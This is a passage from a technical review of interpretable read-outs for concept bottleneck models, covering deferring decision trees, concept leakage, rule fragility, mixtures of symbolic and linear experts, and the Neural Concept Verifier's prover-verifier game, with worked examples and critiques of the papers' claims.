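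Their simplest method grows an ordinary tree and then chooses whether each leaf should classify its examples or defer to the black box. A leaf defers if the black box's mistakes on the leaf's training examples, plus a penalty of $\lambda$ per example, total less than the leaf's own mistakes. Suppose a leaf has 20 photographs, of which 12 show the most common species, and the black box classifies 18 of the 20 correctly. Predicting the most common species for every photograph gives 8 mistakes. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the total for deferring is $2 + 4 = 6$, so the leaf defers. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the total is $2 + 8 = 10$, so it doesn't. Raising $\lambda$ therefore increases coverage, the share of inputs that the tree classifies itself.

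They also tried methods that take deferral into account while growing the tree, but on average over 15 datasets, all the methods came within 0.6 points of one another. They proved that if the black box is equally accurate everywhere and the original tree is as accurate as possible, no other way of growing the tree can improve accuracy by more than 12.5 points at the same coverage.

They then tested the idea on CUB-200 with all 112 concepts, against a soft CBM whose read-out is a neural network with about 60,000 parameters. A tree of depth 8 on hard concepts, combined with a black box, matched this baseline's accuracy with the tree handling 57% of the photographs. For those photographs, a user gets a sufficient explanation of at most eight tests.

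For the other 43%, a black-box image network with 22.2 million parameters predicts the species from the pixels, without using the concepts. In one example, the tree identifies a green kingfisher by itself. A belted kingfisher gives the same results on the first four tests, but its back is grey, so it reaches a leaf that defers to the network, which identifies it correctly. The user can see which tests led to the deferral, but not why the network classified the bird as a belted kingfisher. Correcting a concept can move the photograph to a leaf that gives an answer, but it cannot change the network's prediction.

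The tree and the black box together match the baseline's accuracy. The tree might be less accurate than the baseline on the photographs it classifies itself, with the black box making up the difference on the rest. The tree also depends on the concept encoder, so a path can describe a bird wrongly even when it ends at the right species.

Part of the 43% may be due to the depth limit. A tree of depth 8 has at most 256 leaves and needs at least 200 to cover 200 species, so nearly every test would have to divide the remaining species evenly. A deeper tree might defer less often, but its explanations would be longer. The result is promising, but it comes from one dataset, and Schwartz and colleagues call for tests on more.

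### Trees on hard and soft concepts

A tree's accuracy depends heavily on whether it uses hard or soft scores. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trees using 45 bird concepts classified 46.5% of photographs correctly with hard scores and 55.6% with soft scores. Some of the gain may come from leakage, but comparing the two trees side by side doesn't reveal where it happens, because a different threshold at the first test can change everything below it.

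The paper's method therefore starts with a tree trained on the true, hard labels. For each leaf, it tries to extend the tree using the training examples that end there. The extension uses the encoder's probabilities for the concepts already on the path and the hard labels for the other concepts. The minimum number of examples per leaf stays the same, so a new split should be possible only if the probabilities contain information that the hard labels don't. The information gain of the new split measures the leakage.

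In one case, the hard tree could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extension separated them by checking whether the probability of "solid breast pattern" was above 70%. Red-headed woodpeckers have plain white breasts and usually scored higher. Red-bellied woodpeckers often have orange spots, which probably made the encoder less sure. The split therefore depends on the encoder's confidence, not on whether the breast is solid. If both species have the same hard label for this concept, replacing the scores with labels sends them down the same branch.

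Another case used handwritten digits, described by their length, thickness and width. On one path, extending the tree raised accuracy from 45% to 58%, with an information gain of 0.23 bits. When the encoder was trained jointly with a read-out, extending the same path gave an accuracy of 81%, with a gain of 0.97 bits. This would be expected if joint training encodes the answer in the concept scores.

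Confining soft scores to these extensions limits leakage to a few known places but loses most of the accuracy gained from soft scores. On the bird data, the extended tree scored 47.4%, less than a point above the hard tree and 8 points below the soft one. The difference between the hard and soft trees is not purely due to leakage, because the soft tree can use probabilities from its first test onward, which also lets it account for uncertain concepts.

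Some thresholds make little sense. In one tree for intensive care patients, a split predicted that patients were more likely to survive if the encoder was over 90% confident that their kidneys were in severe condition. This tree allowed leaves with as few as 30 patients. When the minimum was 50, the tree contained no soft thresholds. A strange threshold on a small group is probably noise, and raising the minimum leaf size is a simple way to check.

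### Long rules are fragile

A rule that joins concepts with AND is true only if every part is true, so one wrong concept score can make it fail. If each concept is correct 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that all $n$ concepts in a rule are correct is $0.95^n$:

| Concepts in the rule | Probability that all are correct |
|---|---|
| 2 | 90% |
| 8 | 66% |
| 10 | 60% |
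| 20 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

Even with an accurate encoder, a ten-concept rule that should be true will come out true only about 60% of the time, and a 100-concept rule almost never will. With 99% accuracy per concept, the ten-concept rule will come out true about 90% of the time and the 100-concept rule about 37%.

Real errors do less damage than this, for two reasons. They tend to occur together, for example on blurred photographs, which leaves more photographs with no errors. An error also doesn't always change the output. A rule that is false because of one concept usually stays false if another concept is wrong, and a tree may have the same species at several leaves.

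A weighted sum can tolerate errors much better than a long rule. For CUB-200, a linear read-out can choose the species whose 112 labels are closest to the scores. If every other species differs from the correct one in at least 11 labels, five wrong scores cannot change the answer. A rule that required all 112 labels to match would fail after a single error. Splitting the decision into short rules avoids some of this fragility but discards the redundancy that lets the weighted sum tolerate errors.

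Fuzzy logic can make a long rule look more certain than it is. DCR takes the minimum of the concept scores, so a rule with ten concepts at 0.95 outputs 0.95. But if the scores are calibrated probabilities and the concepts are independent, the probability that the rule is true is 0.60. Multiplying the scores, another standard version of AND, would give this probability. DCR can produce long rules because its default setting keeps about half the concepts when all of them seem equally relevant. With 112 concepts, a rule would have about 56, and if each were predicted with 95% accuracy and independent errors, all of them would be correct only 6% of the time. Users can change the setting to get shorter rules.

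Even a large tree can have short paths, since a balanced tree with 256 leaves needs only eight tests per input, but the whole tree is much harder to read. When *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* lowered the minimum leaf size on the handwritten digits from 150 examples to 20, the tree grew from 147 nodes to 795, and accuracy rose from 49.6% to 55.1%. Lowering it to 5 produced a tree of 2,455 nodes, too many to take in, and raised accuracy only to 55.2%.

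Trees and rules can also change a great deal when the training data change slightly. If "red belly" and "red breast" separate the species almost equally well, a few photographs can determine which one CART tests first, and every later test depends on that choice. As with the curves of overlapping concepts, the first concept on a path is therefore not necessarily the most important trait of the species. In the 2021 study of the entropy-based network, Barbiero and colleagues trained each model on five overlapping portions of the data and measured how often the same concepts recurred in the rules for a class. This consistency was 21% for trees and 36% for the network on the bird data, and 72% for trees and 46% for the network on the democracy data.

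## Can the relationship be written as a few short equations?

Trees and rules work by testing concepts one at a time. They are awkward when the output depends on a sum, a product or a smooth curve, all of which an equation can state directly. A model can also use several simple equations in place of one complicated one. For "Either Dog or Car", with $c_1$ for the dog and $c_2$ for the car, two linear equations are enough:

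- If $c_1 = 0$, output $c_2$.
- If $c_1 = 1$, output $1 - c_2$.

Neither equation can represent the rule alone, because the non-linearity comes entirely from switching between them. Each equation is an expert, meaning one of several read-outs in a model, and the selector is the part that chooses which expert applies to an input. This selector is as easy to read as the experts because it only checks whether there is a dog.

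### New weights for every input

Some models have no fixed set of experts and instead generate new weights for each input. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) starts from a weighted sum of the inputs and lets the weights depend on the input:

$$f(x) = \theta_1(x)\,x_1 + \theta_2(x)\,x_2 + \dots + \theta_n(x)\,x_n$$

A neural network computes the weights $\theta_i(x)$, and for any single input the explanation looks like an ordinary weighted sum. But the paper acknowledges that without further constraints such a model is "surely no more interpretable than" any other deep network. The paper therefore requires the weights to change slowly, so that similar inputs get similar weights.

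LICEM, from *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* (2024), generates weights for concepts. These weights can make a model respond strongly to its concepts, but not reliably. In the paper's tests on restaurant reviews, changing the "food" concept had an average effect of 0.75 on LICEM's output and 0.29 on that of a concept embedding model, whose read-out is not interpretable. On drug reviews, changing the "effectiveness" concept had an effect of 0.14 on LICEM's output and 0.43 on the concept embedding model's.

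If the weights are unrestricted, the network could identify the species first and then produce weights that give the right output. The rules that the Deep Concept Reasoner generates for each photograph have the same weakness.

### A fixed set of equations

In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) propose learning a small, fixed set of equations that a person can read before using the model. They compared this approach with LICEM on the weight that links brown underparts to the crested auklet, a seabird. Across photographs, LICEM's weights for this concept were spread continuously around zero, while a model with two linear experts used only two values.

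The framework represents each equation as an expression tree, a diagram with a node for every concept, number and operation. For example, $8\sin(\theta) + 10$ has six nodes: the concept $\theta$, the numbers 8 and 10, and the operations sine, multiplication and addition. The paper's main measure of complexity is the total number of nodes across all the experts. This is only a rough measure of readability, since a sine and an addition each count as one node.

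The whole model is a formula for the probability of the concepts $c$ and the output $y$ given an input $x$:

$$P(c, y \mid x) = P(c \mid x)\,\big[\,q_1(x)\,P_1(y \mid c) + q_2(x)\,P_2(y \mid c) + \dots + q_M(x)\,P_M(y \mid c)\,\big]$$

The first factor is the concept encoder. The selector assigns a probability $q_m(x)$ to each of the $M$ experts, and applying expert $m$'s equation to the concept scores gives $P_m(y \mid c)$. The selector receives the input or an embedding of it, while the experts receive only the concepts.

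During training, the selector steadily concentrates its probability on one expert for each input. For each prediction, the model draws one expert at random according to these probabilities and uses only that expert's equation, so a user sees a single equation instead of a blend. If the probability is still spread across several experts, though, the same input could get a different equation another time.

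Several earlier designs are special cases. A standard CBM has one linear expert, and the Concept-based Memory Reasoner has a finite set of logical rules. LICEM corresponds to an unlimited number of linear experts. De Santis and colleagues add one model with several linear experts and a second, symbolic model that searches for the form of each equation as well as its numbers.

### How many experts a curve needs

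Two propositions in the paper describe what such models can represent. According to the first, either of two designs can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes:

- a single expert that uses addition, multiplication and one suitable non-linear function, such as a sine
- a large enough set of linear experts

The single expert can fit the relationship accurately because its equation can be a whole neural network written out as a tree. This guarantees accuracy, but the equation may be unreadable. Linear experts can also fit the relationship because many short straight pieces can follow any curve.

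The second proposition limits the error when each expert is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ and each covers an equal share of the concept space. If there are $n$ concepts, each ranging from $a$ to $b$, then

$$\text{largest error} \le C \cdot \frac{(b-a)^{k+1}}{M^{(k+1)/n}} \cdot \lVert f^{(k+1)} \rVert$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and the last factor measures how much the true function $f$ departs from a polynomial of degree $k$. For linear experts, $k = 1$ and this factor measures curvature, so a nearly straight function needs few experts.

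With more concepts, the exponent $(k+1)/n$ is smaller and the bound shrinks more slowly as experts are added. For linear experts the bound is proportional to $M^{-2/n}$, so halving it takes $2^{n/2}$ times as many experts. That is twice as many for two concepts, 32 times as many for ten, and about $7 \times 10^{16}$ times as many for the 112 concepts of CUB-200. This is the worst case, and a function that is non-linear in only a few concepts needs far fewer experts. But the proposition gives no reason to expect that a handful of linear experts can approximate an arbitrary function of many concepts.

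### Searching for the form of an equation

Symbolic regression searches for a short equation that fits the data well. The symbolic model uses PySR, a program that evolves populations of expression trees by making small changes to them and keeping the trees that best combine accuracy with simplicity. The user lists the permitted operations. De Santis and colleagues allowed arithmetic, powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions for tasks with numerical outputs, but only addition, subtraction and multiplication for classification.

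Training has three stages:

1. A concept encoder, a selector and $M$ small neural networks train together. The networks are placeholders for the equations, and the selector learns to divide the examples among them.
2. For each placeholder, PySR searches for an equation that reproduces its outputs on the examples that the selector sends to it.
3. The equations replace the placeholders. Their form stays fixed while training adjusts their numbers, the encoder and the selector.

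In the first stage, the placeholders learn from the true concept labels instead of the encoder's predictions, so training doesn't push the encoder to put extra information in the concept scores. Because the search is separate, users can also get equations with different operations without retraining the encoder or the selector. The search is slow when there are many operations or concepts, and someone has to choose the number of experts in advance.

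### Recovering known equations

To test whether the search finds the right equation, De Santis and colleagues used four regression datasets whose true equations are known:

- Pendulum has computer-generated pictures of a pendulum and a lamp. The concepts are two angles, and the output is the ball's horizontal position, which equals $8\sin(\theta) + 10$.
- dSprites-Exp has white shapes on a black background. The output is $\exp(\sin(2\pi x) + \cos(2\pi y))$, where $x$ and $y$ give the shape's position.
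- MNIST-Arithm has pictures of two handwritten digits, which are the concepts. The output is their sum, difference, product or quotient.
- MAWPS has mathematical word problems. The concepts are three numbers, and the answer follows one of four formulas, such as $N_0(N_1 + N_2)$.

On Pendulum, the symbolic model found $8.00\sin(\theta) + 10.00$. It also ignored the angle of the lamp, which is irrelevant. The comparison with linear experts shows how much the right operation can save:

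| Read-out | Average error | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| One linear expert | 3.04 | 8 |
| Two linear experts | 1.74 | 16 |
| Five linear experts | 0.72 | 40 |
| One symbolic expert | 0.33 | 13 |
| The true equation | 0.24 | 6 |

Even the true equation produces errors, because the encoder's estimates of the angle are inaccurate. The symbolic expert averages 13 nodes because some runs produced longer equations than others.

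The paper measures how close a learned equation is to the true one by tree edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one expression tree into the other. In the main results, the average distance was zero or nearly zero on Pendulum, MNIST-Arithm and MAWPS, but 13 on dSprites-Exp. Recovery is less dependable than these averages suggest, because in another set of runs, reported in the appendix, the average distance on Pendulum was 7.0, with wide variation. The appendix also lists the exact dSprites-Exp equation among those the model learned, so the search can find it but often doesn't.

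A learned equation can also have the right form but a wrong coefficient. For subtraction on MNIST-Arithm, the model learned "first digit minus 0.83 times second digit". Anyone who knows subtraction would spot the mistake, but someone using the method to discover an unknown relationship would have no correct value to compare 0.83 with.

Restricting the permitted operations affects both the accuracy and the length of the equations. De Santis and colleagues tried three lists, meant to represent users with different amounts of mathematical training:

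| Read-out | Pendulum error | Pendulum nodes | MAWPS error | MAWPS nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 3.80 | 3 | 2.73 | 4 |
| With multiplication added | 2.12 | 19 | 1.29 | 24 |
| Full list | 0.46 | 6 | 1.36 | 24 |
| Neural experts | 0.46 | 706 | 1.05 | 3,592 |

On Pendulum, removing the sine made the equation three times as long and over four times less accurate, because the search had to approximate the sine with a polynomial. MAWPS needs only arithmetic, so the longer list didn't help there. The test shows that the method can produce equations from a given list, but it had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people find the equations easier to understand.

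The neural experts' error of 0.46 on Pendulum also depends on their size. In the appendix, a much smaller neural expert with about 37 nodes had an error of 2.4, so a neural network must be large enough to match the six-node equation. Replacing PySR with KANs, which use learned curves, gave a slightly lower error on three of the four datasets, but the equations were much longer, with about 890 nodes on MAWPS.

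### Why accuracy can hide a wrong equation

On MNIST-Arithm, four linear experts had an average error of 2.74, compared with 2.85 for four symbolic experts and 2.67 for the true equations. The linear experts did this well even though a linear equation cannot multiply or divide two digits, because the encoder's errors in recognizing the digits are large enough to obscure the difference between right and wrong equations.

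Interventions replace the encoder's concept scores with their true values, which tests the equation without the encoder's mistakes. When De Santis and colleagues added a little noise to the inputs and intervened on more and more of the concepts, the symbolic model's error fell to nearly zero on the regression tasks. This is much better evidence for an equation than low error on ordinary test examples.

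LICEM was more accurate than the true equations on MNIST-Arithm, with an error of 1.55, partly because its encoder estimated the digits more accurately, with an average error of 0.58 instead of 0.92. The rest of the advantage may come from information that enters through the generated weights. When half of every input was random noise, LICEM's error reached about 100, and correcting all the concepts did not bring it back down, presumably because the network was still generating weights from the noisy input. The symbolic model's error did come back down when its concepts were corrected.

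### A formula for a particle classifier

Symbolic regression can also describe a classifier that has already been trained. In *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers*, Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn (2026) applied it to a classifier that predicts whether a quark or a gluon started a jet, a spray of particles from a high-energy collision. Their concepts are seven quantities that physicists already use, such as the number of particles in the jet. A program computes these exactly, so there are no encoder mistakes.

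They trained a small neural network on the seven quantities and then used PySR to find a formula for its output. The formula they chose has 26 nodes and uses five of the seven:

$$0.89\tanh^3\!\left(\frac{0.008\,C^2}{D^2(C-0.29)^2} - 0.008\,S\,r + \frac{0.56}{n}\right) + 0.061$$

Here $n$ is the number of particles divided by 100, $S$ is the diversity of particle types, $r$ describes how energy spreads out from the jet's axis, $C$ measures how the energy of pairs of particles varies with the angle between them, and $D$ measures how unequally the particles share the jet's momentum. Because the formula multiplies and divides these variables by one another, no set of separate curves could replace it exactly.

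The formula ranks jets as well as the small network does. Both have an AUC of 0.874, meaning a random quark jet scores higher than a random gluon jet 87.4% of the time. A larger network that takes every particle in the jet as input reaches 0.902. Since the small network is flexible but does no better than the formula on the same seven quantities, most of the gap to 0.902 probably comes from information those quantities leave out.

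However, a matching AUC is a fairly weak test, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. When Vent and colleagues used only the number of particles, every formula from $17.7/n$ (where $n$ is the plain count) to much longer ones had an AUC of 0.839, since all of them fall as the number rises. The longer formulas improved only the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

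The main formula isn't unique either. Five searches at the same length produced five different formulas, all with an AUC of 0.874, so interpreting individual terms is risky. For instance, if $C$ is exactly 0.29, the first term above is infinite and the formula outputs 0.951 however many particles the jet contains. None of the other four formulas does this at that value. The five formulas agree on most jets, but they would lead a physicist to different explanations of why a jet looks like a quark jet.

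The formula also did not generalise much better than the network. On jets from a different simulation program, its AUC fell to 0.801 and the small network's to 0.796. A compact formula shares the weaknesses of the classifier it imitates, but Vent and colleagues point out that it makes them easier to trace, because one can see which quantities differ between the two simulations.

### Equations for classifying photographs

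Classification is a harder test of whether equations can be short, because every class needs its own equation. De Santis and colleagues used CUB-200, CIFAR-10 with more than 100 automatically generated concepts, and AWA2, which has 85 concepts and photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They also made versions of AWA2 and CUB-200 without most of the concepts.

With the full lists of concepts, linear experts were at least as accurate as symbolic experts. They also responded best to interventions among the models with a fixed set of readable equations or rules. Even when the symbolic search could multiply concepts, it often returned equations that didn't. With nine AWA2 concepts, for example, its equations for squirrels and deer are weighted sums.

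Some of the products it did use are weighted sums in disguise. The equation for the Laysan albatross includes the term

$$1.66\,g\,(-1.15\,g - 0.40)$$

where $g$ is the score for grey underparts. Since the model rounds this score to 0 or 1, the term is equivalent to a weight of −2.57.

Logical rules performed much worse on long lists of concepts. The Concept-based Memory Reasoner classified about 0.5% of CUB-200 photographs and around 10% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, no better than guessing. The Deep Concept Reasoner scored 20% and 17%. De Santis and colleagues describe logical rules as reaching nearly 100% error on both datasets, but this is true only of the Memory Reasoner on CUB-200. They attribute the errors to the fragility of long rules. To check this, they trained the models on random subsets of the concepts. As the subsets grew, the rule-based models became less accurate and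 the linear ones more accurate.

These linear models are long, though. A single linear expert for CUB-200 has about 67,000 nodes, or 337 per species, and five experts have about 89,000. A person can check the equation for one species, but checking all 200 would take a long time.

### Information that enters through the selector

De Santis and colleagues argue that a finite set of experts makes the model globally interpretable, meaning that a person can inspect and verify everything it might do before using it. This is true of the read-out when there is only one expert, as on Pendulum. With several experts, a person can inspect every equation but can't see why a particular one is chosen, because the selector is a neural network that reads the input directly. They list this as a limitation.

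The selector can also supply part of the answer. Once the concept scores are fixed, only $M$ outputs are possible, one for each expert, so the choice of expert can add at most $\log_2 M$ bits of information about the answer beyond what the concepts provide. The limit is one bit for two experts and about 2.3 bits for five.

One bit is enough to answer any yes-or-no question, as with the Memory Reasoner's two rules "dog" and "NOT dog". Identifying one of 50 equally likely kinds of animal takes 5.6 bits, so a selector with two experts can't identify the animal alone. But it only has to separate the animals that the concepts don't distinguish.

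Readers can use the paper's results to test whether several linear experts merely approximate a curved function of the concepts. If so, the experts should perform no better than one flexible neural network that reads the same concepts. If they perform much better, the selector is probably supplying information that the concepts lack.

| Dataset | One linear expert | One neural expert | Two linear experts | Network without concepts |
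|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWA2, 85 concepts | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| AWA2, 9 concepts | 74.2% | 74.5% | 97.3% | 97.6% |
| CUB-200, 112 concepts | 68.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% | 81.7% |
| CUB-200, reduced list | 54.6% | 56.1% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.5% | 81.8% | 85.5% | 87.6% |

With nine AWA2 concepts, a neural expert is barely better than a linear one, so accuracy is limited by the concepts rather than the form of the equation. Some animals have identical scores on all nine, which include "stripes", "paws" and "flippers", and a single expert of either kind can't tell those animals apart. Adding a second linear expert raises accuracy by 23 points, probably because the selector takes the photograph as input and separates such animals by sending them to different experts. With all 85 concepts, the selector has nothing left to add, and a second expert makes no difference.

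De Santis and colleagues present this as an advantage because multiple experts compensate for missing concepts, which does make the model more accurate. But a user who reads the winning equation will see weights on stripes, paws and flippers, while the information used to tell two animals apart is unnamed and missing from the explanation.

MNIST-Arithm is a more benign case. The arithmetic operation isn't among the concepts, so the selector has to infer it from the picture, but an equation such as "first digit times second digit" shows the user which operation the selector recognised. Adding the operation to the concepts would make this explicit.

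The linear experts for the same dataset seem to have divided the work in a less helpful way. One of their equations is close to addition, and another lies between subtraction and division. The remaining two both look like multiplication:

$$3.77a + 3.73b - 1.04 \qquad\qquad 2.65a + 2.65b - 1.35$$

The first equation gives 55.2 for 7 × 8 and the second gives 25.2 for 5 × 5, so the first appears to handle large products and the second smaller ones. If so, the selector estimates the size of the answer before either equation is used.

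Intervening to correct a concept doesn't change which equation the selector picks, so the output can still be wrong. Suppose a picture shows 7 × 3, but the 3 looks like an 8 and the selector picks the equation for large products. After correcting the 8 to a 3, that equation gives 36.5. A symbolic expert that multiplies the digits would give the correct answer, 21.

For "Either Dog or Car", a correction can have no effect. If the encoder and the selector both mistake a cat for a dog, and there is no car, the selector chooses the equation $1 - c_2$ and the model outputs "yes". Setting the dog score $c_1$ to 0 doesn't change the output, because $c_1$ isn't in that equation. A single symbolic expert, $c_1 + c_2 - 2c_1c_2$, would avoid the problem.

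Another solution would be to give the selector only the concepts, as in the two-line version at the start of this section. A small decision tree could choose the expert, so that a person could follow the whole decision and correcting a concept could change which equation applies. The model would be less accurate when concepts are missing, because it could no longer get the missing information from the photograph. On the nine-concept version of AWA2, it would probably score close to the single neural expert's 74.5%.

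## Can a neural network make the decision if it sees only a few concepts?

*Neural Concept Verifier* makes a read-out interpretable by restricting its input, whereas curves, rules and equations restrict its form. The read-out can be any neural network, but for each decision it receives only a few concept scores, such as 32 out of 10,000. The list of those concepts is the explanation. It is useful only if the concepts determine the output, which high accuracy does not prove.

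### Why accuracy is not enough

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and mostly applied it to pixels. In one of its examples, a classifier has to separate photographs of boats from photographs of islands, and sea and sky are equally common in both classes. One network selects a part of each photograph and a second network classifies that part. If the two train together, the first can learn to select sea to signal "boat" and sky to signal "island", and the second can learn to read those signals. The accuracy is then perfect, even though the selected parts have nothing to do with boats or islands.

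Wäldchen and colleagues add a third network and train it to select parts that lead to the wrong class. It can select the sky in a photograph of a boat, and the classifier will answer "island". The classifier is allowed to abstain, so it learns to do so when it sees only sea or sky. The code then no longer works, so the helpful network has to select part of the boat.

Wäldchen and colleagues tested this on census records by training a classifier to accept only men. They removed marital status and relationship from the records because those fields can reveal a person's sex by themselves. The classifier saw one field per person, and a penalty discouraged the helpful network from selecting "sex". Without the adversary, that network selected "education" for men and working hours for women, so the choice of field revealed the person's sex. With the adversary, it selected "sex" despite the penalty.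 Under a heavier penalty it avoided "sex" again, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

### How the Neural Concept Verifier works

The Neural Concept Verifier (NCV) plays the same game with concepts. It has four parts:

1. A pretrained concept extractor computes the scores and stays fixed. For photographs, the scores are the similarities that the vision-language model CLIP assigns between the image and 10,000 common words and phrases. For the computer-generated CLEVR-Hans scenes, there are 64 scores that describe the objects.
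2. A cooperative prover reads all the scores and selects 32 of them for a photograph or 12 for a scene. NCV sets the others to 0.
3. An adversarial prover selects the same number from the same scores.
4. The verifier, a neural network, receives one of the two selections without knowing which prover made it. It outputs a class or abstains.

Let $p_y$ be the probability that the verifier gives to the correct class, and $p_\bot$ the probability that it gives to abstaining. The losses are

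$$L_{\text{coop}} = -\log p_y \qquad\qquad L_{\text{adv}} = -\log(p_y + p_\bot)$$

where the probabilities in $L_{\text{coop}}$ come from the cooperative selection and those in $L_{\text{adv}}$ from the adversarial one. The paper writes $L_{\text{adv}}$ as a sum of two terms, which simplifies to this. Training adjusts the cooperative prover to lower $L_{\text{coop}}$, the adversarial prover to raise $L_{\text{adv}}$, and the verifier to lower

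$$(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{coop}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

A strict choice between keeping and dropping a concept has no gradient, so the provers train with graded selections, while the verifier trains with strict ones. After training, NCV discards the adversarial prover. For a new photograph, the cooperative prover selects 32 concepts and the verifier classifies it using only those.

### What the guarantee requires

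Completeness is the probability that the verifier outputs the correct class from the cooperative selection, so it is the model's ordinary accuracy. Soundness is the probability that the verifier outputs the correct class or abstains on the adversarial selection. Neither number means much alone, since a verifier that always abstained would have 100% soundness but 0% completeness.

Wäldchen and colleagues use these two numbers to bound a third, precision. To compute the precision of a selection, take all the inputs that have the same values for the selected concepts, and find the share that belong to the same class. If the average precision is high, the selected concepts almost determine the class. For two classes, they prove that

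$$\text{precision} \ge 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_s/\alpha}{1 - \varepsilon_c + \kappa\,\varepsilon_s/(\alpha B)}$$

Here $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_s$ are the error rates for completeness and soundness in whichever class is worse, and $B$ is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. All three can be estimated from test data, but $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ in general cannot.

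The quantity $\kappa$ is large when a group of features is spread over many inputs in one class but concentrated in a few inputs in the other. Suppose class A has six pictures of one fruit each and one picture of six fish, while class B has six pictures of one fish each and one picture of the same six fruits. The cooperative prover can select a fruit for class A and a fish for class B, which works for 12 of the 14 pictures. The adversary can exploit this code only in the other two. Completeness and soundness are both 86%, but precision is only 50% because each fruit and each fish appears once in each class. Here $\kappa$ is 6.

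The quantity $\alpha$ compares the adversary's success with the cooperative prover's success on inputs where a convincing selection exists. If $\alpha$ is small, soundness may be high only because the adversary is weak. NCV gives both provers the same architecture, which makes a very small $\alpha$ less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The guarantee depends heavily on these unknowns. With two equally common classes, errors of 1% each and $\alpha = 1$, the bound guarantees a precision of 98% if $\kappa$ is 1, but only 49% if $\kappa$ is 100. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ cannot exceed the number of possible selections from one input, but that limit is about three trillion when 12 scores are selected out of 64. The paper on NCV suggests a much lower limit, the number of active concepts, but that would apply only if each selection were a single concept.

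Precision is also uninformative for photographs, because CLIP similarities are continuous and almost no two photographs have exactly the same values for 32 concepts. Any selection therefore matches only one photograph and has a precision of 100%, even if the concepts are irrelevant. For this reason, the paper treats the theory as motivation and does not compute the bound.

Soundness was measured against one trained adversary, and the adversarial loss made a large difference. When the verifier was trained without it, completeness stayed high but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet-1k. With the loss, soundness was above 99.9% on both. A stronger adversary might still find misleading selections.

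### Does the game improve accuracy?

The last column of this table gives the accuracy of the same verifier network before the game, when it could read every concept score.

| Dataset | NCV completeness | NCV soundness | Verifier with all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.32% | 99.99% | 85.96% |
| COCOLogic | 75.42% | 97.87% | 81.39% |
| ImageNet-1k | 67.04% | 99.94% | 77.07% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 98.92% | 100.00% | 98.13% |
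| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.89% | 100.00% | 97.83% |

In the main comparison in *Neural Concept Verifier*, NCV beats a CBM with a neural read-out by 4.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.3 on COCOLogic, but on ImageNet-1k it scores 1.6 points below even the linear CBM. The paper states that the models it compares share a concept extractor, but its results list different extractors for the photographs. The CBMs use SpLiCE, which describes each image by a sparse set of concepts, while NCV starts from all 10,000 similarities.

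The change of extractor seems to explain the gains. Given all the concept similarities, the verifier network was already 6.7 points more accurate than the neural CBM on CIFAR-100. The game lowered the verifier's accuracy by 2.6 points on CIFAR-100, 6.0 on COCOLogic and 10.0 on ImageNet-1k. These drops are approximate, because the paper doesn't specify which images the figures with all concepts come from, and the COCOLogic figure with all concepts may not be balanced accuracy, as NCV's is.

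On the CLEVR-Hans scenes, all the concept-based models use the same extractor. On the seven-class version, NCV scores 8.8 points above the linear CBM but almost the same as the neural CBM. The advantage therefore comes from the neural read-out, and the game does not lower the score here.

The number of concepts needed depends on the task. On CLEVR-Hans7, NCV still reaches 96.7% with four of the 64 scores. On ImageNet-1k, it reaches 56.0% with four concepts, 64.6% with 16 and 69.0% with 64. Selecting concepts works far better than selecting pixels. A version of the game that uses pixels reached 35.1% on ImageNet-1k and 15.3% on CIFAR-100.

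The game may also reduce reliance on shortcuts. This table gives test accuracies on the versions of CLEVR-Hans that have a shortcut in the training images, as the share of training images without the shortcut varies.

| Training images without the shortcut | CLEVR-Hans3: neural CBM | CLEVR-Hans3: NCV | CLEVR-Hans7: neural CBM | CLEVR-Hans7: NCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.04% | 94.21% | 90.69% | 92.23% |
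| 1% | 94.84% | 97.11% | 92.65% | 94.68% |
| 5% | 96.13% | 98.88% | 95.19% | 96.24% |
| 20% | 98.09% | 98.82% | 97.00% | 97.74% |

The paper claims the highest test accuracy for NCV in every setting, but the neural CBM did slightly better on CLEVR-Hans3 with no clean images. A selection that always includes the shortcut can be complete and sound on the training data, so the game alone does not discourage it. With only 105 clean images (1%), NCV is ahead by about two points on both datasets. This lead is better evidence for the game than the results on photographs, because the extractor is the same.

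### The list of concepts is not the rule

NCV's explanation lists the concepts the verifier received, but not how it combined them. Suppose a present concept scores +1, an absent one −1 and a hidden one 0. One verifier has learned "Either Dog or Car", and another the opposite rule, "both or neither". The cooperative prover selects "dog" and "car" for every photograph.

| Photograph | Selected scores | Either Dog or Car | Both or neither |
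|---|---|---|---|
| Dog only | dog +1, car −1 | Yes | No |
| Car only | dog −1, car +1 | Yes | No |
| Both | dog +1, car +1 | No | Yes |
| Neither | dog −1, car −1 | No | Yes |

If both verifiers abstain whenever either score is hidden, each has 100% completeness and soundness. Their explanations for each photograph are identical, even though they always give opposite answers.

The example uses −1 for an absent concept because NCV hides a concept by setting its score to 0. If 0 also meant "absent", the adversary could hide the car in a photograph with a dog and a car, and the verifier could not distinguish that photograph from one with only a dog.

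With two yes-or-no concepts, a person can recover the rule by running the verifier on all four combinations. Twelve concepts have 4,096 combinations, and 32 have more than four billion. CLIP scores are also graded rather than yes-or-no, so even testing all these combinations would not cover every case.

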